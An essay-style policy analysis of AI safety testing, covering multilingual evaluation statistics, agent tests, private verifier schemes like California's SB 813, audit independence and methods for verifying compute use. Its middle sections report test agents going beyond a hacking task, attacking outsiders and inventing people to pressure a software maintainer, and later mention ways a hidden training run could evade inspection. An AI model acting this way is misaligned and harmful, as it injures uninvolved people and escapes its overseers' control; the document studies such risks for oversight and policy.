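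Zhang and colleagues found the largest values of τ mainly in prompts about physical harm, such as theft and weapons, and in languages with less training data. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, though a few serious mistranslations produced extreme values. Native speakers also found prompts that were correctly translated but didn't fit the culture, which is compatible with the Network's call for better adaptation of prompts. Mistranslated or unsuitable prompts may have little effect on an average over thousands of answers, but they matter a lot if a regulator is deciding about a single category in one language.

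In languages with less training data, the same prompt was also more likely to get a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. The Network ran each prompt only once, so its results were least informative in the languages that most needed testing. Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt ten times, but they relied on an automated judge to grade the answers and checked it against native speakers in only three of the languages other than English. In their sample of 300 answers, the judge agreed with humans at least 93% of the time, which suggests that newer judges may do better than the one the Network used.

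### How many prompts a test needs

As models improve, testers will more often see no failures in a category, but this does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 different prompts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. A perfect result on 100 prompts therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3%. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of prompts.

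| Prompts with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100, as for violent crime in the Network's exercise | 3% |
| 251, as for jailbreaking | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 prompts for each category of harm in each language. Ten languages and five categories would take 15,000 prompts, more than twice as many as the Network used. At two minutes per answer, a person would need 500 hours to grade one model. Asking 100 prompts three times each would take less work to prepare, but it would cover only 100 ways of asking.

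A rule that allows no failures would also reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% limit, has a 55% chance of completing 300 prompts without a failure. With 1,000 prompts, a tester can allow up to four failures and be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and the same model would pass about 95% of the time. But across 50 combinations of language and category, it would still fail two or three on average, so the requirement should allow a retest with new prompts.

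Testers could limit costs by starting with 100 prompts in every country and language, then using larger samples where failures appear or would be especially serious. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's institute similarly advises testers with few resources to identify which result would change a decision and to start with light tests before going deeper.

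Testing a model on a sample of ordinary prompts cannot show that it will withstand a determined attacker, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough for an attacker seeking help with weapons, so testers checking for this risk need to search for weaknesses in every language, as an attacker would.

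### From chatbots to agents

Testing is harder when the model can take actions. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises the Network's third exercise, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, and hacking separately. For fraud and leaks, the institutes assembled about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 software tools. They had to decide whether to translate the tools, including their names, as well as the instructions.

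The agents passed about 40% of these safety tests in English, which was slightly better overall than the other languages but worse in some categories. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier test of conversations, the best combinations of model and category had reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that safeguards designed for conversation may not carry over well to actions.

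Automated judges also had more difficulty with agents. The two judges disagreed with human annotators 23% and 28% of the time on average, and they were more lenient than the annotators in most languages. An agent may do something unsafe halfway through a task and still finish with a harmless result, so a grader has to examine every step.

In the hacking part, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the same tasks with different settings. Doubling the limit on text the agents could process and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference. This finding may be out of date, because in 2026 UK AISI found that giving agents more computing power changed how capable they appeared. A country that tested with a low limit could therefore approve a model that another country found dangerous with a higher one. In the hacking tests, the agents also ran into faults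 in the test software in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so some failures may have been due to the software rather than a lack of ability.

The Network turned some of its experience into guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), named by the Network's initials, is for outside testers who use existing tests. Its main recommendations include:

- checking automated judges against humans on a representative sample,
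- calculating in advance how many prompts the test needs,
- running each prompt several times and reporting the uncertainty,
- using separate questions for adjusting the test and for the final result,
- recording the model version, the settings and whether safeguards were on.

To rely on each other's tests through mutual recognition, governments will need records like these, because a difference between two results might come from a setting rather than the model.

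The document also mentions a statistical way to combine human and automated grading. Suppose the automated judge grades 10,000 answers and finds 10% unacceptable. Humans then grade a random 400 of them and find 20% unacceptable, where the judge found 10% of the same 400 unacceptable. Adding the 10-point difference to the judge's overall rate gives a corrected estimate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The 400 human grades alone would give a margin of about 4 points, so a judge this inaccurate adds only a little precision, though a better one would add much more.

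The guidance leaves out most of the tests that a common requirement on dangerous models would need. It does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with a task, or the interpretation of results. Most of the Network's own multilingual exercise would also be out of scope, because it tested safeguards. Starting with this narrow scope is sensible, since members are more likely to agree on record-keeping than on how much danger to accept. UK AISI says agents are the next priority.

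NAAIMES advises using the same criteria and graders whenever testers compare models. This is good advice within one language, but it will be hard to follow across ten. No human team can grade all ten, and an automated judge that can read them all may be much better at some than others. The institutes will have to keep different graders and measure how much their grading differs.

### When the test itself is dangerous

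Hacking tests for frontier models often need more access than the public gets. To measure a model's full capabilities, testers may turn off its safeguards and connect it to the internet. UK AISI did both in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents then took harmful actions against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the task. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped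 the tests within about an hour.

The challenge was difficult, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to target outsiders. The institute had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran, and it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access as models became more capable. But UK AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

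In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported on simulated repeats of the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Testers therefore can't rely on telling a model where the test ends.

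UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Australia's government drew similar lessons in its November guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, which advises testers to limit an agent's access, rehearse an emergency shutdown, and not rely only on instructions or a model's own safeguards.

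OpenAI reported that Irregular, a private company that tests its models, made a similar mistake in the same month by accidentally leaving the models with access to the public internet during a hacking exercise. Theft is also a risk. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* describes research by RUSI, a British defence institute, on how attackers could exploit the special access that outside testers receive. Giving such access to more institutes or private verifiers creates more places where an agent could escape or an attacker could break in.

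Governments can reduce this risk by dividing the tests by the access each one needs. Testing whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests in Kiswahili requires only the public version, so many countries can do it safely. Tests with safeguards off should take place at a few secure sites. If there were only one, its mistakes could mislead every country that relied on it, but ten would add a lot of risk for little extra information.

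Countries without a secure site could still take part. They could propose tasks, send observers and receive the records of each run, with dangerous details removed. People there who speak the language being tested could also grade the answers remotely. For example, a laboratory in London may be able to contain a dangerous agent, but it will still need Kiswahili speakers in Nairobi or Dar es Salaam to interpret what the agent writes in that language.

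## Approving private verifiers and keeping them independent

A government without secure laboratories or enough specialists can approve private verifiers to check AI companies on its behalf. California passed a law to do this in September 2026, and Illinois now requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. The companies usually pay for these checks and control the models, documents and staff that a verifier needs to see. The government has to decide who is competent to verify, and how to protect verifiers from losing income or access when they report unfavorable findings.

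### A market for regulation

The best-known argument for such a scheme comes from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the technical knowledge and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Their alternative works as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents for driverless cars.
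2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods would achieve the outcome.
3. It requires each company to buy regulation from one of them, which sets detailed rules for the company and checks it.
4. It oversees the private regulators and takes away the licence of any that fail to secure the outcome.

Private regulators would compete for clients, which should give them a reason to invent better and cheaper tests. A single regulator could also hold licences in both Kenya and Germany and work towards a different outcome in each. The two governments would then share a source of evidence, but each would keep the power to define harm.

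A company can shop around for a private regulator that is easy to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by holding regulators to the outcomes it sets. That could work for driverless cars, because crashes are common enough to count. For rare catastrophes, the government would need to judge regulators by something more frequent, such as how often a second examination of the same model finds dangers that the first one missed.

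### What happened to SB 813

California's SB 813 started out close to this idea. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the 2025 text had the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant had to submit a plan for keeping risks acceptable, including risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control. Once designated, an organization could certify models, and had to withdraw the certificate from any that no longer met its requirements.

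In return, developers got some legal protection. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise (a *rebuttable presumption*). That person would have to prove carelessness from documents that the developer holds. The presumption gave developers a reason to join a voluntary scheme, but also to look for a certificate that was easy to get. For example, a developer that faces $100 million in claims a year might expect to pay $50 million without a certificate and $20 million with one. The certificate would save it $30 million a year even if the verifier had not made the model any safer.

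Legislators later dropped the certificates and the presumption. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and one for substantially exceeding it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes a supporter, the Omidyar Network, describing a system in which the state sets outcomes such as safety and privacy and accredited experts verify them. This is nearly the same division of work as Hadfield and Clark's, except that participation would be voluntary for companies. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for everything from healthcare to cybersecurity.

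The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September has neither the commission nor the two levels. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to the state's Government Operations Agency, which will designate approved verifiers as independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028 the agency must:

- decide what applicants have to submit, including their qualifications and proposed methods,
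- write and publish the criteria for becoming an IVO,
- write procedures for suspending or removing one.

The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report annually on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding or governance, starting at least 12 months after its designation. The law sets no date for the first designation.

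SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO, although Newsom's office described it and a companion bill as first-in-the-nation safeguards. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a better rule than the presumption because a court can give a thorough audit more weight than a superficial one, but it also gives developers less reason to ask for an audit. California has kept the licensing step of a regulatory market but left out the outcome set by government and the requirement that companies buy verification.

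An audit may also show less than people expect. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California's main law on frontier models requires large developers to publish and implement their own safety frameworks. A verifier could correctly conclude that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both done so, even though the two companies set different limits for cyberattacks.

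According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the companion bill, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits from that date. During 2028, designated IVOs in California could therefore be competing with auditors who have met no state standard.

### Other states and the risk of fragmentation

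Illinois took a different approach when Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. The bill, as the Assembly committee summarized it before the signing, requires developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. It gives the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the job and requires the auditor to describe any significant failure to comply. It lets the state's attorney general and emergency management agency read the reports, while the public gets a summary from the developer.

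Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also covers Virginia, which has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The draft federal Great American AI Act would also license verifiers, which it calls IVOs.

| Measure | What it does | Must developers hire a verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Sets up a process for designating IVOs | No |
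| California AB 1405 | Creates a registry and bans covered audits by unregistered auditors | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires an annual audit and gives the auditor access | Yes, if they are large frontier developers |
| Virginia HB 797 | Starts a study of licensing | No |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Would license verifiers through a federal centre | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers |

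The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills. It said they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing, and so add to fragmentation. TechNet, another trade group, made a similar argument against the June version of SB 813. It pointed to proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

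For audits, as in the dispute over federal preemption, the problem is mainly duplicated paperwork. The final version of SB 813 also addresses part of the objection by removing the advanced standard that TechNet criticised and requiring the agency to follow existing standards and accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable. States could still disagree about which verifiers are qualified. If Virginia refused to accept one that California had approved, a developer might have to pay for an unnecessary second audit. The states could avoid this by recognising each other's approvals, provided each could still reject a verifier that had done poor work.

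The cost of an audit matters more to small companies. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 10% at one that earns $20 million. This may be one reason OpenAI could comfortably support both California laws and the Illinois one. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois protects small developers, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model. Subsidizing that company's audit with public money would be safer than exempting it.

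### What verifiers know how to check

A licence implies that its holder can do the work, but business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 described the field of AI auditing as "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or auditors. They had an interest in saying so, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also called AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. It discussed making auditing a profession, which could help with training and ethics but would not by itself produce better tests.

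In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. But it says an effective assessment also requires tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to, some idea of how people will use or misuse a system, and agreement about which risks matter most. It thinks all three are still difficult to obtain.

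Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR but was giving a personal view, is more sceptical when the risk is that humans could lose control of AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" has got ahead of the science of this risk. Companies don't make standard claims about it that others could check. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, since training may just have taught it to do well on the tests.

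California could respond by approving verifiers for particular tasks. A security firm could already show that it can check who has access to a model's weights, and a group of Kiswahili speakers could show that it can grade refusals in Kiswahili. SB 813 lets non-profits and academic institutions apply as well as companies, so a community organisation with the right skills could in principle become an IVO. For loss of control, the state would do better to ask for a published investigation than a certificate, with the evidence and remaining uncertainties included.

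### Who pays the verifier and who chooses it

Under SB 813, an IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The company cannot control the IVO, and the IVO cannot depend on the company for its operations or management. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they still allow a company to hire a different IVO the next year.

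A verifier that makes $400,000 a year in profit from one client, and expects to keep that client for another five years, would lose $2 million if failing the client's model ended the contract. That gives it a reason to pass a model that should fail, even without a bribe, and its staff may sincerely persuade themselves that a borderline result is good enough.

Financial auditing has long had this problem. The Transparency Coalition argues that accounting firms stake their reputations, and gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came out. But that risk hadn't made Andersen careful enough. Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other services, so a dispute over the accounts could have cost Andersen both.

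Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors of public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, gave the job of hiring auditors to a committee of independent directors, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. But companies still pay their own auditors. The board's inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The figure for all audits is probably lower, because the board deliberately looks at riskier ones, but inspection has clearly not solved the problem.

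Better evidence supports changing who pays. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and that the plants reduced their pollution.

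The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI model. Even so, the result is a good reason for states to collect a levy from developers, pay verifiers from it, and choose a verifier by lot from those qualified for the task. The developer could object to a verifier with links to a competitor, but not to one with a record of strict verdicts. With only two or three qualified verifiers, the lottery would do less to protect independence, but paying verifiers from the levy would still help.

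Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026, suggesting that governments could fund evaluators directly or through a pool. For now, it chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and Accenture, a consulting company that also helps clients adopt Anthropic's models. Anthropic's test of independence rules out evaluators that own shares in the company they assess. California's agency will have to decide whether a business partnership like Accenture's also disqualifies an evaluator. The European Union named 60 independent experts itself in June, rather than leaving the choice to developers, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

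### An inquiry that ran on OpenAI's credits

METR does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, but it can still depend on them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they spent six days at OpenAI and received no fee. However, they used about $400,000 worth of free credits that OpenAI gave them for running its models.

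The credits look bad but were probably the smaller problem. METR could spend them only on the analysis, whereas OpenAI's other powers affected what the investigators could learn or publish:

- OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was out of scope, as were the company's safeguards and its plans for fixing the faults.
- The investigators could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved.
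- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, although METR could describe the terms and disclose important redactions.

The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol analyse about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators noticed errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. A rival company's model might have been more independent, but using it would have meant sending the rival OpenAI's confidential records. A verifier could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if the model were good enough.

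In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that they wanted to keep good relations with companies and not discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. The footnote shows that verifiers can feel pressure to stay on good terms with a company even when it isn't paying them. A verifier with a legal right of access, like an auditor in Illinois, would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

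OpenAI also deserves some credit. It had planned a two-day visit, but after the investigators raised problems with the data, it invited them back twice and gave them much fuller records. A public fund could have paid for the computing. Even an inquiry of this size every month would cost the fund $4.8 million a year, which a levy on a handful of large developers could easily cover.

Readers could also misunderstand what the inquiry had verified. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims. A company that publishes its own account alongside an independent one should have to state which parts the independent investigators examined.

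### What a verifier may see and publish

METR's work on Anthropic suggests that voluntary reviewers can still criticize the companies they review. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

In October, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's next risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the internal version, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. They tentatively agreed that misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because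 Anthropic's safeguards or training were good enough. The withheld examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This shows the value of access, since someone with only the public report would have had a higher opinion of the monitoring. But the public still could not see the examples and decide whether METR had interpreted them correctly. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It did not use the veto or redact anything, but its contract with METR did not meet the standard in a law it had proposed four months earlier, under which evaluators could generally publish what they liked, apart from confidential information.

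The terms have since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. For the reviews that followed in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that material had been redacted and whether a finding depended on it. In one of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

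More access came with more redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But a regulator in Nairobi reading the report has to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

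Cotra argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements of this sort. Where publishing the evidence would be dangerous or would unfairly help competitors, another verifier or a government institute could instead read the full version and publish whether it agreed. If Kenya could nominate this second reader, it would keep more of its power to judge evidence than if it had to accept the word of an evaluator Anthropic had chosen.

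SB 813 does little about this. It doesn't require anyone to publish the results of an audit. Its redaction rules are good, but they apply to the IVO's annual report on its own methods and funding. When an IVO redacts that report, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Illinois requires a public summary of the audit, but the developer publishes it. If the auditor wrote the summary, the developer would find it harder to leave out the worst findings.

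### Employees who talk to verifiers

A verifier with access to documents still needs employees to explain them and to point out what is missing. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

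The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements which account is right. Carelessly sharing details of a model's weaknesses could harm a company or the public, so OpenAI needs some rules about sensitive information. But if an employee can lose their job over a conversation with an evaluator, colleagues may answer only the questions a manager has approved. This could happen even if OpenAI was justified in all three cases.

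Clearer rules would protect both sides. Before an inquiry starts, the company and the verifier could agree on which information staff may share, through which secure channel, and who decides in doubtful cases. The verifier should also be able to interview employees without a manager present. California's frontier AI law of 2025 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Private verifiers aren't on that list, and SB 813 does not add them. The legislature could extend the same protection to employees who talk to an IVO that their company has hired.

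### Removing a bad verifier

SB 813 tells the agency what to consider when it writes its procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. The list includes:

- failing to follow appropriate standards,
- misrepresenting facts in an application or audit report,
- conflicts of interest,
- poor records or lapses in cybersecurity,
- conduct that raises reasonable doubts about integrity, objectivity or competence.

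Most of these concern how the verifier behaves, and only the last clearly covers a verifier that is honest but often wrong. To find such verifiers, the agency would have to repeat some of their work. It could also give several of them a test model with known faults and count how many each finds. The law permits such checks but does not require them.

The penalty needed to deter false approvals depends on who chooses the verifier. The verifier in the earlier example would lose $2 million by refusing to approve its client. If the agency re-examines one audit in ten and catches every false approval among them, the penalty has to exceed $20 million to make leniency unprofitable. A verifier with ten such clients might lose that much if it lost its licence, but one with only two would lose $4 million and might risk a false approval. If the agency assigned clients by lot, a verifier would lose no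 future business by refusing to approve one, so a much smaller penalty would be enough.

The power to remove verifiers can also make them less independent. A governor trying to please a large employer could press the agency to drop an IVO that had failed the company's model, and a developer could file repeated complaints against a strict one. Publishing the reasons for every removal and allowing a quick appeal would make the power harder to abuse.

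The agency should also take complaints from people outside the industry. Under SB 813, it must consult consumer, labour and civil society groups "as appropriate", but the bill guarantees working-group seats only to company engineers and safety experts. A midwives' association might discover that an audited chatbot was giving dangerous advice in rural districts, even though the IVO had reported no fault in the company's controls. The association should be able to send its evidence to the agency, get a reply within a fixed time, and have the agency check whether the IVO had missed the same fault in other companies' products.

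## Checking compliance across borders without a central inspector

California can re-examine the work of a verifier it has approved, but it cannot send inspectors into a data centre in Shenzhen, nor can Kenya send them into one in California. Governments that want to rely on each other's claims about frontier models need evidence that would convince someone who distrusts its source. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

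A distrustful government may want to check four claims:

1. Developers declared every large training run.
2. The model that people use is the one the verifier tested.
3. The verifier ran the test as reported.
4. The safeguards around the model still work in daily use.

These claims need different evidence. A complete register of training runs would not show whether a company had swapped one model for another, and proof that it had not would not rule out a second model in a data centre nobody knows about.

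### Whether anyone trained a large model in secret

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, so it is harder to hide than most work with software. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system of inspections based on this fact. It has three parts:

- Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
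- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors and the developer then check together whether that transcript would have produced the snapshots.
- Countries that make chips track each new one, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would only have to examine a random sample of chips. If an operator uses 5,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 5,000. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to 45%, and inspectors would have to examine about 300 chips to raise it to 95% again. But sampling works only for chips on the inspectors' list. Shavit also noted that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the security features the system needs.

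Later researchers have looked for ways to monitor chips from the outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an operator can hide a training run: misreporting what a known data centre is doing, or using a secret one.

Compute accounting deals with misreporting by comparing the work an operator declares with the work its chips could have done. A site with 20,000 chips has 600,000 chip-days to account for in a 30-day month. If the operator declares 570,000 for permitted work and says the chips were idle for the rest, but sensors can measure activity only to within 5%, the remaining 30,000 chip-days could have gone into a secret run. At a realistic speed for Nvidia's H100 chip, about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would provide about 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The operator would need more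 than eight years to reach the threshold at that rate. At a site with a million chips, the same 5% would reach it in about two months, so the largest sites need the most precise measurement.

One way to check compliance is to measure electricity use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, for 23.4 hours. A statistical model learned the pattern of permitted work, here idling and answering prompts, and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of recording that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. However, if the operator secretly trains an AI model while recording the permitted work, the statistical model learns to treat training as normal and doesn't flag it. Someone the other side trusts would therefore have to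 supervise that first recording.

False alarms could also overwhelm inspectors. If a monitor checked each of 1,000 chips once a minute and raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, it would raise 1,440 a day. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reduces this problem by accumulating evidence over a long run. Its detector uses a power meter to look for the regular rhythm of training, in which many chips finish a step together, then begin the next. It caught most disguised runs within a day, and only one of the disguises tested weakened it.

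Inspectors could also monitor a data centre's network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that records a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic in and out. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. This check could reveal undeclared work at the site, but not whether the operator has more chips elsewhere.

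### Chips that nobody has declared

Finding hidden data centres is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international agreements, and concludes that this is the first task to fail as dangerous training needs fewer chips. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings that house only 15%. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so governments could probably find more. Even so, hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of chips have no known owner.

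Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At the speed given above, 10,000 H100s would reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold in about 290 days. A site just too small to be detected reliably could therefore take less than a year to train a model that the bill covers.

An operator could also spread one training run over several smaller sites. Training would be slower and more complicated because the sites have to exchange results over long distances. But if they lost no speed, ten sites with 10,000 chips each could reach the threshold in about a month. Each site might fall below the limit when judged separately, so inspectors would have to add up the work of all sites under common control and check the traffic between them. Shavit's system and most later ones also leave out small-scale training, which can change what an existing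 model does.

New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes a machine needed to produce them. Governments can count chips at the factory, but the chips may then pass through several resellers. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, although the true number is very uncertain.

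Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, whose team compared five ways to check where a chip is. Only two met all the team's criteria: physical inspection, and timing how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did. But timing cannot show whether a chip in a permitted location is being used for forbidden work.

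On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that companies outside the US that rent out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which lets customers verify their chips' identity and location. The tool covers over 100,000 chips, or roughly half a percent of Epoch AI's total. It supports audits by the US Commerce Department, so it helps one government check others. Under a mutual agreement, Chinese or Kenyan officials would also need a way to check chips in Texas.

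### Confirming that the deployed model is the tested one

A developer can prove which model it is using by publishing a *hash* of the weights instead of the weights themselves. A hash is a short code that a standard formula calculates from a file. The common formula SHA-256 gives a 64-character hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one.

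A published hash works as a *commitment*, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) defines by two properties. It is *binding*, meaning the developer cannot later present a different file that matches it, and *hiding*, meaning it reveals nothing about the contents. A plain hash is enough to hide billions of weights, since nobody could guess them all, but it would not hide which of 100 known tests a verifier planned to use, because anyone could hash all 100 and compare the results with the published hash. The verifier can prevent this by adding a long random number to the test before hashing it.

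The following scheme mostly follows Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, with invented parties:

1. A developer in California finishes a model and publishes the hash of its weights in a public log that nobody can secretly edit.
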